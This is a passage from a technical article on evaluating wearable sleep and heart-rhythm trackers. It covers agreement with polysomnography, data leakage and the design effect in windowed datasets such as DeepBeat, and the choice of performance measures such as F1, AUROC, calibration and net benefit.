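The detector would also understate the benefit of treatment. If its recognition rates stay the same from night to night, it shows only 45% of any real change, by the same algebra as for AF burden. Two extra hours of sleep would therefore appear as 54 minutes.

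### An industry standard based on epochs

The Consumer Technology Association's *Performance Criteria and Testing Protocols for Features in Sleep Tracking Consumer Technology* (ANSI/CTA/NSF-2052.3, 2019) acknowledges that accuracy alone may mislead because people are asleep for most of the night. It requires testers to report accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and kappa for sleep versus wake, but only accuracy for sleep stages, which are optional. It refers to a "compliance" level that devices must reach, but the section meant to define this level gives no minimum score.

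The standard lists minutes awake and asleep among its essential measures, but its classification tests do not require the error in minutes or limits of agreement. The stated reason is that other measures derive from the basic ones and "will reflect accuracy or inaccuracy of the elemental measures". They do, but the two nights show that the same epoch-level performance can produce a small or a large error in minutes. A reader who knows the sensitivity, specificity and a patient's usual sleep can estimate the average error, but not how much it varies between people.

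The standard's preface suggests a more direct check for one-off events such as falling asleep, either averaging the absolute timing error over nights and people or counting the nights on which the error stays within a set tolerance.

### The framework of Menghini and colleagues

Menghini, Cellini and colleagues, in *A standardized framework for testing the performance of sleep-tracking technology*, proposed a procedure that tests both the endpoints and the epochs. The accompanying code, SRI's *AnalyticalPipeline v1.0.0*, works as follows:

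1. Align the device and polysomnography recordings epoch by epoch, and keep only the time between lights-off and lights-on.
2. Calculate every endpoint twice for each person, once from each recording.
3. Subtract the polysomnography value from the device value, and list the differences person by person so that outliers are visible.
4. Check whether the error depends on the quantity measured by fitting the line: difference = b₀ + b₁ × polysomnography value. If the 95% confidence interval for the slope b₁ includes zero, report the mean difference as the bias. Otherwise, report the line.
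5. Check whether the scatter around the line also changes. If it is constant, the limits of agreement are the bias ± 1.96 standard deviations of the scatter. If it changes, fit another line, c₀ + c₁ × polysomnography value, to the absolute size of the scatter. The limits are then the bias ± 2.46 × (c₀ + c₁ × polysomnography value).
6. Tabulate how the device labelled the epochs of each true stage, and calculate accuracy, sensitivity and specificity for each person and for the group.

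The factor 2.46 comes from the normal distribution, whose standard deviation is about 1.25 times its mean absolute deviation. The code also tests whether the differences are normally distributed. If they are not, it recommends a logarithmic transformation or bootstrap confidence intervals, which it computes by repeatedly resampling the participants.

The fourth step would expose the detector in the two-night example, whose error follows the line

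error = 240 − 0.55 × true sleep time

The bias is zero at 436 minutes of sleep. A study of healthy people who averaged 436 minutes would report no bias, and a company could truthfully advertise that result to people with insomnia. The slope would reveal the problem if the study included enough short nights to estimate it. In SRI's sample data, the slope for wake after sleep onset is −0.8 (95% confidence interval −1.18 to −0.41), so measured wake time would increase by only about 12 minutes for an extra hour awake.

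The SRI code plots the differences against the polysomnography value by default, whereas Bland and Altman originally plotted them against the average of the two methods. The SRI default makes the slope easier to interpret, but it is open to dispute. If the technician makes random errors, they push the polysomnography value and the difference in opposite directions, so even a perfect device would show a slight negative slope.

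### Six wrist devices against polysomnography

Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, tested 62 adults, of whom 52 were men. Some were healthy and others had suspected sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Each spent one night in the sleep laboratory of Antwerp University Hospital, wearing two to four of the devices during polysomnography. One technician scored all the recordings. The table shows errors in minutes, with limits of agreement in brackets.

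| Device (nights) | Sleep epochs recognised | Wake epochs recognised | Kappa | Error in total sleep time | Error in wake after sleep onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitbit Sense (37) | 93% | 49% | 0.42 | +6 (−125 to +137) | −12 (−83 to +58) |
| Fitbit Charge 5 (39) | 92% | 48% | 0.41 | +11 (−70 to +93) | −17 (−117 to +83) |
| Whoop 4.0 (40) | 94% | 40% | 0.37 | +24 (−101 to +150) | −19 (−112 to +74) |
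| Withings Scanwatch (41) | 94% | 31% | 0.22 | +40 (−93 to +172) | −48 (−128 to +33) |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 (25) | 96% | 29% | 0.21 | +38 (−83 to +160) | −38 (−92 to +15) |
| Apple Watch Series 8 (20) | 96% | 52% | 0.53 | +20 (−38 to +78) | −21 (−75 to +32) |

All six devices detected more than 90% of sleep epochs, but even the best detected only about half of wake epochs. The Garmin detected 96% of sleep epochs partly because it rarely labelled anything as wake. It recorded an average of 4 minutes awake after sleep onset, when the true average was 42.

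The Fitbit Sense had the smallest average error in total sleep time, at 6 minutes, but its limits of agreement spanned more than four hours, nearly as wide as the Withings Scanwatch's, which were the widest. If the Sense showed seven hours of sleep, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 hours 43 minutes to 9 hours 5 minutes. Schyvens and colleagues found a statistically significant difference from polysomnography for the Apple Watch but not for the Sense. The Apple Watch overestimated sleep by 20 minutes on average, but its errors were much more consistent than the Sense's. Widely scattered errors make a bias harder to detect, so the lack of a significant difference does not mean the Sense is more accurate.

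The Sense's limits may be partly an artefact. The study's errors for its light, deep and REM sleep add up to +17 minutes, not +6. The limits for its total time awake, which should mirror those for sleep, are also narrower, at −97 to +62. A few nights with unusual totals could explain both discrepancies. Mirroring the narrower limits would still put the true sleep behind a seven-hour reading anywhere from about 5 hours 23 minutes to 8 hours 2 minutes. (The study's text also says that the Charge 5 underestimated sleep by 5.74 minutes, but the averages in its table give an overestimate of 11.)

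The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much each device's wake after sleep onset rises, on average, for each extra minute a person is awake. The variance of the differences between the device and polysomnography equals the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. Solving for the covariance and dividing it by the polysomnography variance gives a rise of about 0.72 minutes for the Apple Watch, 0.58 for the Whoop and 0.1 or less for the other four. If one person were awake for an hour longer than another, the Apple Watch would show about 43 extra minutes on average and the Fitbit Sense about 3.

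The Sense had the smallest average error in wake after sleep onset, and it recognised nearly as many wake epochs as the Apple Watch (49% versus 52%). Yet the Sense could hardly distinguish good sleepers from bad ones, and a clinician could not have learned this from either figure. Recognition rates averaged over people give a night with 10 minutes awake the same weight as one with three hours, so they can hide failures on the worst nights. With only 20 to 41 nights per device, a few extreme nights could have changed these slopes considerably.

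Whether a device is accurate enough also depends on how acceptable error is defined. *A Validation of Six Wearable Devices for Estimating Sleep, Heart Rate* states that researchers typically consider an estimate of total sleep time clinically satisfactory if its absolute bias is under 30 minutes. Absolute bias here means the average size of the error, regardless of direction. Only the Apple Watch met this criterion, at 28 minutes, while the Charge 5 had an absolute bias of 31 minutes and the Sense 35. Four of the six devices would pass if "absolute bias" were instead taken to mean the size of the average error, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out.

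The definition of sleep efficiency also needs checking. Schyvens and colleagues divided total sleep time by the sleep period, which excludes the time taken to fall asleep, rather than by time in bed. For the person who slept 420 of 480 minutes in bed and took 30 minutes to fall asleep, this gives 93.3% instead of 87.5%.

The comparison between devices is also less direct than it appears in the table, because different people wore different combinations of devices. Data were missing or incomplete for 18 of 43 Garmin nights and 15 of 35 Apple Watch nights, but for none of the 41 Withings nights. The device with the best agreement had missing or incomplete data on over 40% of its nights, which would matter to a clinician choosing a device.

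### Three rings in sleep-clinic patients

In *Performance of wearable finger ring trackers for diagnostic sleep measurement*, Herberger, Aurnhammer and colleagues (2025) applied the Menghini framework to 45 patients at a Berlin sleep laboratory. Their diagnoses included sleep apnoea, insomnia, restless legs syndrome and narcolepsy. Each patient wore three rings for one night during polysomnography. The number of nights with usable data ranged from 31 to 35, depending on the ring. The last three columns give the average error in minutes, with the standard deviation in brackets.

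| Ring | Accuracy | Sleep epochs recognised | Wake epochs recognised | Kappa | Total sleep time | Sleep onset latency | Wake after sleep onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oura | 85% | 93% | 46% | 0.43 | +12 (37) | −3 (13) | −9 (33) |
| SleepOn | 84% | 97% | 37% | 0.44 | +50 (37) | −19 (24) | −31 (32) |
| Circul | 66% | 74% | 35% | 0.10 | −31 (70) | −25 (18) | +57 (62) |

Oura and SleepOn were almost equal in accuracy and kappa, but SleepOn's average error in total sleep time was four times as large. On an average night, Oura labelled about 38 minutes of wakefulness as sleep and 26 minutes of sleep as wakefulness, so these errors mostly cancelled out in the total. SleepOn labelled about 63 minutes of wakefulness as sleep but only 12 minutes of sleep as wakefulness. The nights in SleepOn's analysis also contained more wakefulness, 101 minutes compared with 70 for Oura.

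That difference in wakefulness may come from the analysis. Herberger and colleagues excluded any period at the start or end of the night that a ring had not labeled. The average time to fall asleep, measured by polysomnography, was 10 minutes in the Oura data but 33 to 35 minutes in the data for the other two rings. Oura probably didn't label much of the time patients lay awake before falling asleep, so the analysis dropped those minutes. Oura's latency error of 3 minutes is therefore weak evidence that it can measure how long someone takes to fall asleep.

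The errors were also larger for poor sleep, where they matter most clinically. Oura and SleepOn overestimated short sleep more than long sleep, and all three rings overestimated low sleep efficiency. Herberger and colleagues cite a definition of insomnia that requires more than 30 minutes awake at night, at least three times a week, along with daytime symptoms. Oura's error in wake after sleep onset had a standard deviation of 33 minutes, which is larger than that 30-minute threshold. They conclude that the rings may be useful for studying groups but not for diagnosing individuals.

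By contrast, *Accuracy of 11 Wearable, Nearable, and Airable Consumer Sleep Trackers* found no proportional bias for Oura in sleep efficiency or latency. The results may differ because the studies tested different people, and any difference in how they plotted the errors could also have contributed.

De Zambotti, Vallat and colleagues (2025), in *Toward better evaluation of consumer sleep technologies*, object that Herberger and colleagues collected their data in 2022, before Oura updated its sleep-staging algorithm in June 2023. They also object that Herberger and colleagues used five-minute labels from Oura and copied each one to ten 30-second epochs, although Oura's algorithm normally works with 30-second epochs. Four of the letter's five authors work for Oura, but both points are reasonable. The results should not be applied to a newer version of the algorithm without another test, and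 a five-minute label cannot show a two-minute awakening.

The objection about epoch length does not apply to the Circul ring, which supplied 30-second labels and performed worst. De Zambotti and colleagues also point out that clinicians already use imperfect tools. One of these, actigraphy, estimates sleep from wrist movement and recognised only 28 to 67% of wakefulness in earlier studies, according to Herberger and colleagues. All three rings fall within that range. This is a good reason to use a tracker as supplementary information, as the letter proposes, but it does not make the readings precise enough to diagnose insomnia.

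### When the timing matters

Epoch-level agreement is still necessary because errors can cancel in the total, as they can with coughs and AF burden. If a tracker missed a 30-minute awakening at 3 a.m. and labelled 30 minutes of sleep at 5 a.m. as wakefulness, its totals would be right, but a doctor looking for what woke the patient would examine the wrong part of the night.

In an extreme example, the Circul ring overestimated REM sleep by an average of only 2 minutes a night but correctly identified only 14% of REM epochs. It also labelled 14% each of wake, light-sleep and deep-sleep epochs as REM, so the label was essentially unrelated to whether the patient was in REM sleep. The average was close to correct only because the ring assigned the label about as often as REM occurred. The check for proportional bias also revealed the problem, since the ring overestimated REM in patients who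 had little of it and underestimated it in those who had a lot.

The Fitbit Charge 5 was better, but its average REM error of −0.24 minutes still makes it look much more accurate than its recognition of 60% of REM epochs does. A device can also look better by epoch than by minutes per night. Of the six wrist devices, the Apple Watch recognised the largest share of light-sleep epochs (83%) but also overestimated light sleep the most, by 59 minutes. It often labelled deep sleep as light sleep, an error that is visible in an epoch table but not in a nightly total.

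Some endpoints depend on when sleep stages occur, such as REM latency, the time from falling asleep to the first REM sleep. In *Accuracy of 11 Wearable, Nearable, and Airable Consumer Sleep Trackers*, average errors in REM latency ranged from −50 minutes for the Amazon Halo Rise to +65 minutes for the Google Pixel Watch, against true values of around 90 to 110 minutes. The number of awakenings also depends on how wake epochs are arranged. Thirty one-minute awakenings and one 30-minute awakening produce the same wake after sleep onset, but they could have different causes.

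Developers also need epoch labels to improve the endpoints. Weaver, White and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Sleep and Sleep Stage in Children Using Actigraphy and Heartrate*, trained a neural network on wrist-sensor data from 238 children at a sleep clinic. They gave the rarer classes more weight in training so that the network could not do well by labelling most epochs as sleep. In cross-validation it detected about 95% of sleep, like the detector in the two-night example, but it detected more of the wakefulness (84.5 to 89.6%). A detector that caught 95% of sleep and 85% of wakefulness on the bad night would show 312 minutes of sleep instead of 375, reducing the error from 75 minutes to 12.

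## Many windows from few people

Like the sleep studies, most wearable studies have a huge number of labels from only a few people. Treating every window as separate evidence makes a result look more certain than it is, and some ways of dividing or filtering the windows also make the algorithm look more accurate. A public dataset for detecting AF illustrates several of these problems.

### The DeepBeat dataset

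*Multi-task deep learning for cardiac rhythm detection in wearable devices* (Torres-Soto and Ashley, 2020) describes DeepBeat, a neural network trained on 25-second windows of the pulse signal from wrist sensors. It labels each window as AF or not AF and rates the signal quality. Researchers usually describe the data as over 500,000 windows from 175 people, 108 of them with AF, but the number of windows depends on how the recordings are cut. The tables in *BayesBeat* (Das, Shanto and colleagues, 2020) list 3.3 million windows with overlaps and about 155,000 without, from the same 175 people.

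DeepBeat's published F1 score on the test set was 0.96. Das and colleagues found that it scored much lower on the training set and on the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. They then divided the people differently among the sets and retrained DeepBeat.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original division** | | | |
| People | 137 | 16 | 22 |
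| Windows, including overlapping ones | 2,799,784 | 518,782 | 17,617 |
| Share of windows with AF | 45% | 9% | 24% |
| DeepBeat's F1 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| **Revised division** | | | |
| People | 132 | 20 | 23 |
| Windows, without overlap | 108,171 | 22,294 | 24,579 |
| Share of windows with AF | 38% | 37% | 39% |
| DeepBeat's F1 | not given | not given | 0.65 |

A model normally does best on the data it learned from, so a test score 22 points above the training score was a warning. Das and colleagues identified three faults in the original data split. The test set held only 0.5% of the windows, the share of AF differed greatly between the sets, and the test windows overlapped in time, so the same stretch of signal counted more than once. On the revised test set, DeepBeat's specificity was 57% instead of 99%. Its F1 of 0.65 was not far above the 0.57 a detector would get by labelling every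 window as AF.

DeepBeat's sensitivity was 98% on the original test set but 59% on the validation set. In *Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis*, Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues (2025) attribute the inflated scores to the uneven share of AF. That cannot be the whole explanation, because sensitivity does not depend on how common AF is. The 22 people in the test set were probably easier to classify.

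Torres-Soto and Ashley's original division placed each person in only one set. Later papers such as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) can suggest otherwise, because they describe their new division as removing "overlap".

In a second revision by Moulaeifard and colleagues, the best models reached an AUROC of 0.85. Only five of the 24 people in its test set do not have AF, so all 9,580 windows without AF come from them. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a study from November, still uses a test set with the same counts.

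Neither revision changes the labels. According to the *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), the AF labels reflect each patient's history rather than the rhythm in each window, and the people without AF came from separate recordings made during exercise tests. A network could therefore do well by recognising an exercise test. One result from Moulaeifard and colleagues is consistent with this. A classifier that relied mainly on measures of pulse irregularity, the hallmark of AF, had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while networks given the raw signal reached 0.85. The first classifier may have done poorly because noise made the heartbeats hard to find, but the networks may also have been using something other than rhythm.

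### When the model has already seen the patient

Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training. In wearable studies, it often happens because researchers split windows at random, which puts windows from the same person in both the training and test sets. The shape of a pulse wave depends on a person's arteries and on how the sensor sits, so a model can learn to recognise the person. If that person has AF in every training window, the model can label their test windows correctly without detecting AF.

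Dividing windows at random can put data from almost everyone in a study into both the training and test sets. The dataset in *Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Machine Learning* (2026) originally had 15 windows from each of 35 people. If a researcher randomly assigned 80% of those windows to training and the rest to testing, about 34 of the 35 people would have windows in both sets.

Moulaeifard and colleagues measured the effect in a different task, estimating systolic blood pressure from 10-second pulse windows recorded during surgery. They tested the same methods on people who were also in the training data and on new people. The table shows the average size of the error in mmHg.

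| Method | People also in training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for everyone | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Each person's own median, ignoring the signal | 10.7 | not possible |
| Small neural network (LeNet1d) | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Large neural network (XResNet1d101) | 9.1 | 12.4 |

Knowing who the person is reduces the error by 4 mmHg, even without any pulse data. The large network seems far better than the small one on people whose data were used in training, but the two are equally good on new people. Moulaeifard and colleagues think larger models did better on the familiar people because they could memorise individual patterns. Leakage can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong model as well as overstate its accuracy.

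The shared design was deliberate here, and it suits a device that each user first calibrates with a cuff, but not one that has to work on a new user. The usual remedy is to split the data by participant, so that all of one person's windows go into the same set. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, advise splitting the data before cutting the windows or selecting features.

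Many researchers still do not keep each person's data together when they split it for training and testing. Naseri Jahfari, Tax and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Outcomes From Wearable Data*, reviewed 55 studies and found only eight that used cross-validation grouped by person. Cross-validation divides the data into several parts, or folds, and tests on each in turn. Some of the other studies used a single test set of people who were not in the training data, as Torres-Soto and Ashley did, but five did not report their validation method.

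### How much a window is worth

Even without leakage, a thousand windows from one person are weaker evidence than one window from each of a thousand people. If a detector fails on someone because of an unusual heartbeat or a loose strap, it will probably fail on many of that person's windows. After the first few, these failures add little information about how the detector would perform on other people.

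The design effect, a standard formula from survey statistics, measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of windows per person, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two windows from the same person. For accuracy, ρ describes how much more alike two windows from the same person are than two from different people in whether the model labels them correctly. Dividing the total number of windows by the design effect gives the number of independent windows that would be equally informative.

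Suppose a study has 100 people with 1,000 windows each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, so the 100,000 windows are equivalent to 100,000 / 100.9, or about 990 independent ones. If the detector's accuracy is 90%, treating the windows as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of ±0.2 percentage points. The correct interval is about ±1.9 points, ten times as wide.

| People | Windows per person | Total windows | Equivalent independent windows |
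|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 917 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 991 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 999 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1,982 |

However long the recordings are, the equivalent number cannot exceed the number of people divided by ρ. For 100 people and a ρ of 0.1, that limit is 1,000. Near the limit, recording ten times as long adds almost nothing, but recruiting twice as many people doubles the information.

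With the same ρ, the 9,580 windows from five people in the second revision of DeepBeat would carry about as much information as 50 independent windows, and with a ρ of 0.5, only as much as 10. The formula is approximate because it assumes that each person contributes the same number of windows and that all pairs of windows from one person are equally correlated. In practice, neighbouring windows resemble each other more than windows recorded days apart.

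### Confidence intervals that resample people

Researchers rarely know ρ, but they can avoid needing it by using a bootstrap that resamples people. For a study of 40 people, the steps are:

1. Draw 40 people at random from the study, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the windows of each person drawn, twice if the person was drawn twice.
3. Recalculate the metric.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

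Resampling windows instead would repeat the original mistake, because nearly every resample would contain windows from all 40 people.

No method can compensate for having very few people. In another test of DeepBeat, 15 people wore a sensor at home for about a week, and four of them had AF. DeepBeat detected 925 of 929 AF windows. If those windows were independent, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would be 98.9 to 99.9%. But they came from only four people and total six and a half hours of signal. DeepBeat detected AF in all four people, and the exact 95% interval for 4 out of 4 is 40 to 100%. Bootstrapping would not show this uncertainty, because every resample of four successes is also four successes.

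### What splitting by participant leaves out

Even after splitting their data by participant, researchers usually try several models and settings and report the best result. With few participants, one of those attempts may look good by luck. Alve (2026) examines this problem in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*.

Alve simulated studies of 20, 40 and 80 people, with 8 to 30 windows per person, in which the data had no relation to the diagnosis. No analysis put windows from the same person in both the training and test sets. A sound test at the usual 5% significance level should find an effect in about 5% of such studies.

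| Method | Studies in which it found a non-existent effect |
|---|---|
| Test that treats windows as independent | 70–80% |
| Bootstrap of windows | 68–80% |
| Bootstrap of people | 10–17% |
| Permutation test that repeats the whole analysis | 2.5–10% |

The design effect accounts for most of the failure in the first row. In the simulation, ρ was about 0.74 for each measurement and people had 19 windows on average, which gives a design effect of about 14. The test therefore underestimates the standard error almost fourfold, which by itself would produce false findings about 60% of the time. Adding people did not help. Bootstrapping people works much better but still produces too many false findings, because it resamples the final scores without repeating the training that produced them.

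The permutation test shuffles the diagnoses between people, keeping each person's windows together. It then repeats every step that uses the diagnoses, including dividing people into folds, tuning the models and choosing the best one. After many shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as good as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Each shuffle needs to repeat the choice of model. With eight candidate models, shuffling only after choosing the winner gave false findings in 24% of simulated studies, compared with 4% when each shuffle repeated the choice. Alve ran only 25 to 60 simulations per setting, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact percentages. In small studies, the test also misses more real effects than the bootstrap of people. With 20 people, it found a real effect 25% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the bootstrap.

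Alve also applied the test to two real datasets. In one, wrist movement distinguished 23 people with depression from 32 without it at an AUROC of 0.93. None of 201 shuffles did as well, so p = 1/202, or 0.005. The other had 1,938 windows of smartphone data from 38 students, only seven of whom had depression scores above the cutoff. The AUROC was 0.64, and 9 of 57 shuffles matched or beat it (p = 0.17). Dividing the same students into different folds changed the AUROC by up to 0.19.

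A permutation test cannot show why a model works, as Alve acknowledges. A network that distinguished the DeepBeat groups by recognising exercise tests would easily pass the permutation test, because the association with the labels would be real.

### Pooled and per-person averages

Suppose a seizure detector detects 50 of 50 seizures in one patient and 0 of 2 in another. Pooling the seizures gives a sensitivity of 50/52, or 96%. Averaging the two patients' sensitivities, 100% and 0%, gives 50%.

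The pooled figure is the share of all seizures that the detector caught. It is useful to a hospital unit estimating how many seizures staff would miss, provided its future patients have a similar mix of seizure frequencies. The per-person average estimates how well the detector would work for a new patient. A doctor choosing a device for one patient needs this second figure, along with the spread between patients. An average of 50% could mean that the detector catches half of everyone's seizures or, as here, that it works perfectly for one patient and not at all for another. The results of the 2025 seizure challenge were closer to the second case, with the top five algorithms all failing completely in 15 of 65 patients.

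The per-person average can also mislead, because it gives a patient with 50 seizures the same weight as a patient with only two. A detector that caught half of the second patient's seizures in the long run would still miss both a quarter of the time. Reporting both averages, with the number of events for each person, lets readers see when this matters.

Pooling can also hide poor performance within a person. In *Ambulatory Atrial Fibrillation Monitoring Using Wearable Photoplethysmography with Deep Learning*, Shen, Aliamiri and colleagues (2018) tested a network on about 196,000 windows from 30 people and found an AUROC of 94.8%. Most of the windows came from people who were either always or never in AF, so the pooled figure largely reflects how well the network distinguished one person from another. Among people whose rhythm changed, the AUROC was 85.5%, which is more relevant to measuring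 AF burden.

Per-person results also show how little evidence may separate two models. Shanto, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Based Approach for Patient Similarity*, compared their new method with DeepBeat on the 23 people in the revised test set. They counted a person as having AF if DeepBeat labelled more than half of the windows as AF. The new method had a slightly higher F1, 0.867 compared with 0.857. It correctly identified 13 of the 14 people with AF, compared with DeepBeat's 12, but only 6 of the 9 without AF, compared with DeepBeat's 7. Each method therefore classified 19 of the 23 people correctly.

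### Windows that never get a score

Wearables produce no usable data while they are charging or off the body, and movement can spoil the signal at other times. Many algorithms also reject windows that look unreliable. This is often sensible, because a missing result can be better than a wrong one, but the accuracy figure then covers only the windows the algorithm kept.

Das and colleagues measured the effect on the revised DeepBeat test set. Their model, BayesBeat, estimates its uncertainty and can leave out windows whose uncertainty exceeds a chosen limit. The accuracy figures and the last two columns below are calculated from their published sensitivity, specificity, precision and coverage.

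| Model and windows scored | Share of windows scored | Accuracy | F1 | AF share of scored windows | Share of all AF windows detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesBeat, all | 100% | 72% | 0.67 | 39% | 72% |
| BayesBeat, low uncertainty | 54% | 83% | 0.75 | 35% | 35% |
| DeepBeat, all | 100% | 66% | 0.65 | 39% | 80% |
| DeepBeat, "excellent" signal | 19% | 82% | 0.58 | 18% | 6% |

Filtering out the uncertain windows raised BayesBeat's accuracy by 11 points but halved the share of AF windows it detected. DeepBeat's accuracy rose by 16 points although its F1 fell, because the filter kept about 25% of the windows without AF and only 9% of those with it. The filter may have rejected the irregular pulse of AF as noise, or the people with AF may have had worse recordings. Either way, even a perfect classifier would estimate AF burden from the remaining windows at 18% instead of 39%.

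Filtering can also remove whole people from the results. The per-person rates that Shanto and colleagues report for DeepBeat on "excellent" windows are consistent with results for only 17 of the 23 test people, including 10 of the 14 with AF. DeepBeat identified six of those ten, or 6 of 14 if people without a result count as missed. It identified 12 of 14 when it used every window. Studies can also exclude people before the analysis starts. Torres-Soto and Ashley recruited 132 patients who were about to have an electric shock to restore their heart rhythm, but kept only the 107 whose recordings were long and clear enough.

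Shen and colleagues graphed the effect of filtering. They ranked the test windows by how much the wearer was moving and calculated the AUROC on the stillest 10%, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. A flat curve means that movement does little harm. The artifact tolerance index of Ding and colleagues measures something similar. The curve for Shen and colleagues' network did not fall as they added windows with more movement. It was lower for the stillest fifth, perhaps because some people were wearing the device badly, so stillness is an imperfect guide to signal quality.

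A curve of this kind covers only the windows that exist. Naseri Jahfari and colleagues found that some studies described their data as continuous without reporting how long people took the device off. A report can account for all the time by starting with the full monitoring period and subtracting each loss. For one imaginary person monitored for a week, with a chest patch as the reference standard, it might look like this:

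| | Hours | Hours in AF according to the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring period | 168 | 20 |
| Watch charging or not worn | 28 | 5 |
| Worn, but signal too poor | 56 | 3 |
| Scored | 84 | 12 |

The watch scored 84 of the week's 168 hours, or 50%. If it detected 11 of the 12 hours of AF that occurred in that time, the classifier's sensitivity would be 92%. The patient had 20 hours of AF over the whole week, so the watch would have found only 55% of it.

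The median coverage per person and its range are more informative than a pooled percentage for the whole study, which a few diligent wearers can raise. Researchers should also report the minimum amount of data they required for a result and how many people fell short of it. It helps to separate non-wear from poor signal, because longer battery life can reduce non-wear, while poor signal requires a better sensor or algorithm. Coverage by time of day matters too, since someone who charges a watch for eight hours every night could have 67% coverage but no data on atrial fibrillation during sleep.

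## Which performance measures to report: conflicting guidance

Published advice on which measures to report conflicts. The frameworks for coughs and seizures recommend F1 and reject measures that depend on true negatives. Van Calster and colleagues recommend almost the opposite in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), a review of 32 measures for STRATOS, an international project on statistical methods. They recommend AUROC (which depends on true negatives), a calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition. F1 was the only measure with neither of the two properties they looked for.

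Much of the conflict arises because the guidance documents address different kinds of output. The STRATOS review covers models that give each person a probability of having or developing a condition, while the cough and seizure frameworks cover software that marks events on a timeline.

### Five domains and two properties

Van Calster and colleagues sort the measures into five domains. The last column counts the measures that have both properties.

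| Domain | Question | Example | Both properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do people with the condition get higher probabilities than people without it? | AUROC | 1 of 3 |
| Calibration | Do the probabilities match observed frequencies? | Ratio of observed to expected cases | 6 of 6 |
| Overall performance | How close are the probabilities to the outcomes, coded 0 and 1? | Brier score | 7 of 9 |
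| Classification | Does a threshold put people in the right group? | Accuracy, sensitivity, F1 | 0 of 11 |
| Clinical utility | Do the classifications lead to better decisions? | Net benefit | 3 of 3 |

A performance measure should have two properties. It should be "proper", which means that no model can score better on average than one that gives everyone the correct probability. It should also have a clear focus, either describing statistical performance alone or taking proper account of the harm done by each kind of error. F1 lacks a clear focus because leaving out true negatives is a judgement about which results matter, but nobody has stated the harms behind that judgement.

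No classification measure has both properties, so the review's objection applies to all of them, not just F1. Sensitivity and precision, for example, are also improper. Van Calster and colleagues accept these two as descriptive measures if a study reports sensitivity with specificity, or precision with negative predictive value, in addition to the four recommended items.

### Calibration

The review's worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, its AUROC was 0.91. But there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, so it underestimated risk on average. AUROC does not reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though no woman's estimated risk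 would then exceed 1%.

The simplest check is to compare the average predicted probability with the observed frequency. A stricter check is whether the probabilities are spread too widely. If a model is overconfident, its high probabilities are too high and its low ones too low, and the calibration slope is below 1. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which the authors consider about right.

A calibration plot shows the observed frequency against the predicted probability across the whole range of predictions. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk should have the condition. Van Calster and colleagues prefer the plot to any single number because a model can overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones, and a single number does not show which risks are wrong in which direction. However, the plot needs a fair number of cases. Early recommendations were for at least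 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group, and many wearable studies have far fewer people with the condition.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts hits and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here N is the number of people and t is the decision threshold, the lowest probability at which someone would choose to act. The threshold also reflects how harmful they consider a false alarm relative to the benefit of acting correctly. A surgeon whose threshold for advanced surgery is a 10% chance of malignancy accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. This surgeon therefore treats the harm of an unnecessary operation as one ninth of the benefit of a necessary one, which is the ratio t / (1 − t) = 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9.

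At that threshold ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 benign ones, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.443. A model also has to beat the policies of operating extensively on nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, and operating extensively on everyone, which has a net benefit of 434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9 = 0.428. Multiplying ADNEX's advantage of 0.014 over the second policy by nine converts it into false alarms. Compared with operating extensively on everyone, using ADNEX is worth as much as sparing 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers.

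Clinicians disagree about which threshold to use. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range from 5% to 40%. A decision curve plots net benefit across the whole range, so readers can look up the net benefit at their own threshold.

### How a wrong model can score higher

Van Calster and colleagues use a simulation to demonstrate improper measures. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each, about 30% of whom had the condition, and set the decision threshold at 10%. Because they simulated the data, they knew each person's true probability of having the condition and could distort it. For the second and third rows of the table, they pushed probabilities below a cut-off towards 0 and the others towards 1.

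| Probabilities | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.231 |
| Pushed apart at 30% | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.183 |
| Pushed apart at 50% | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.096 |

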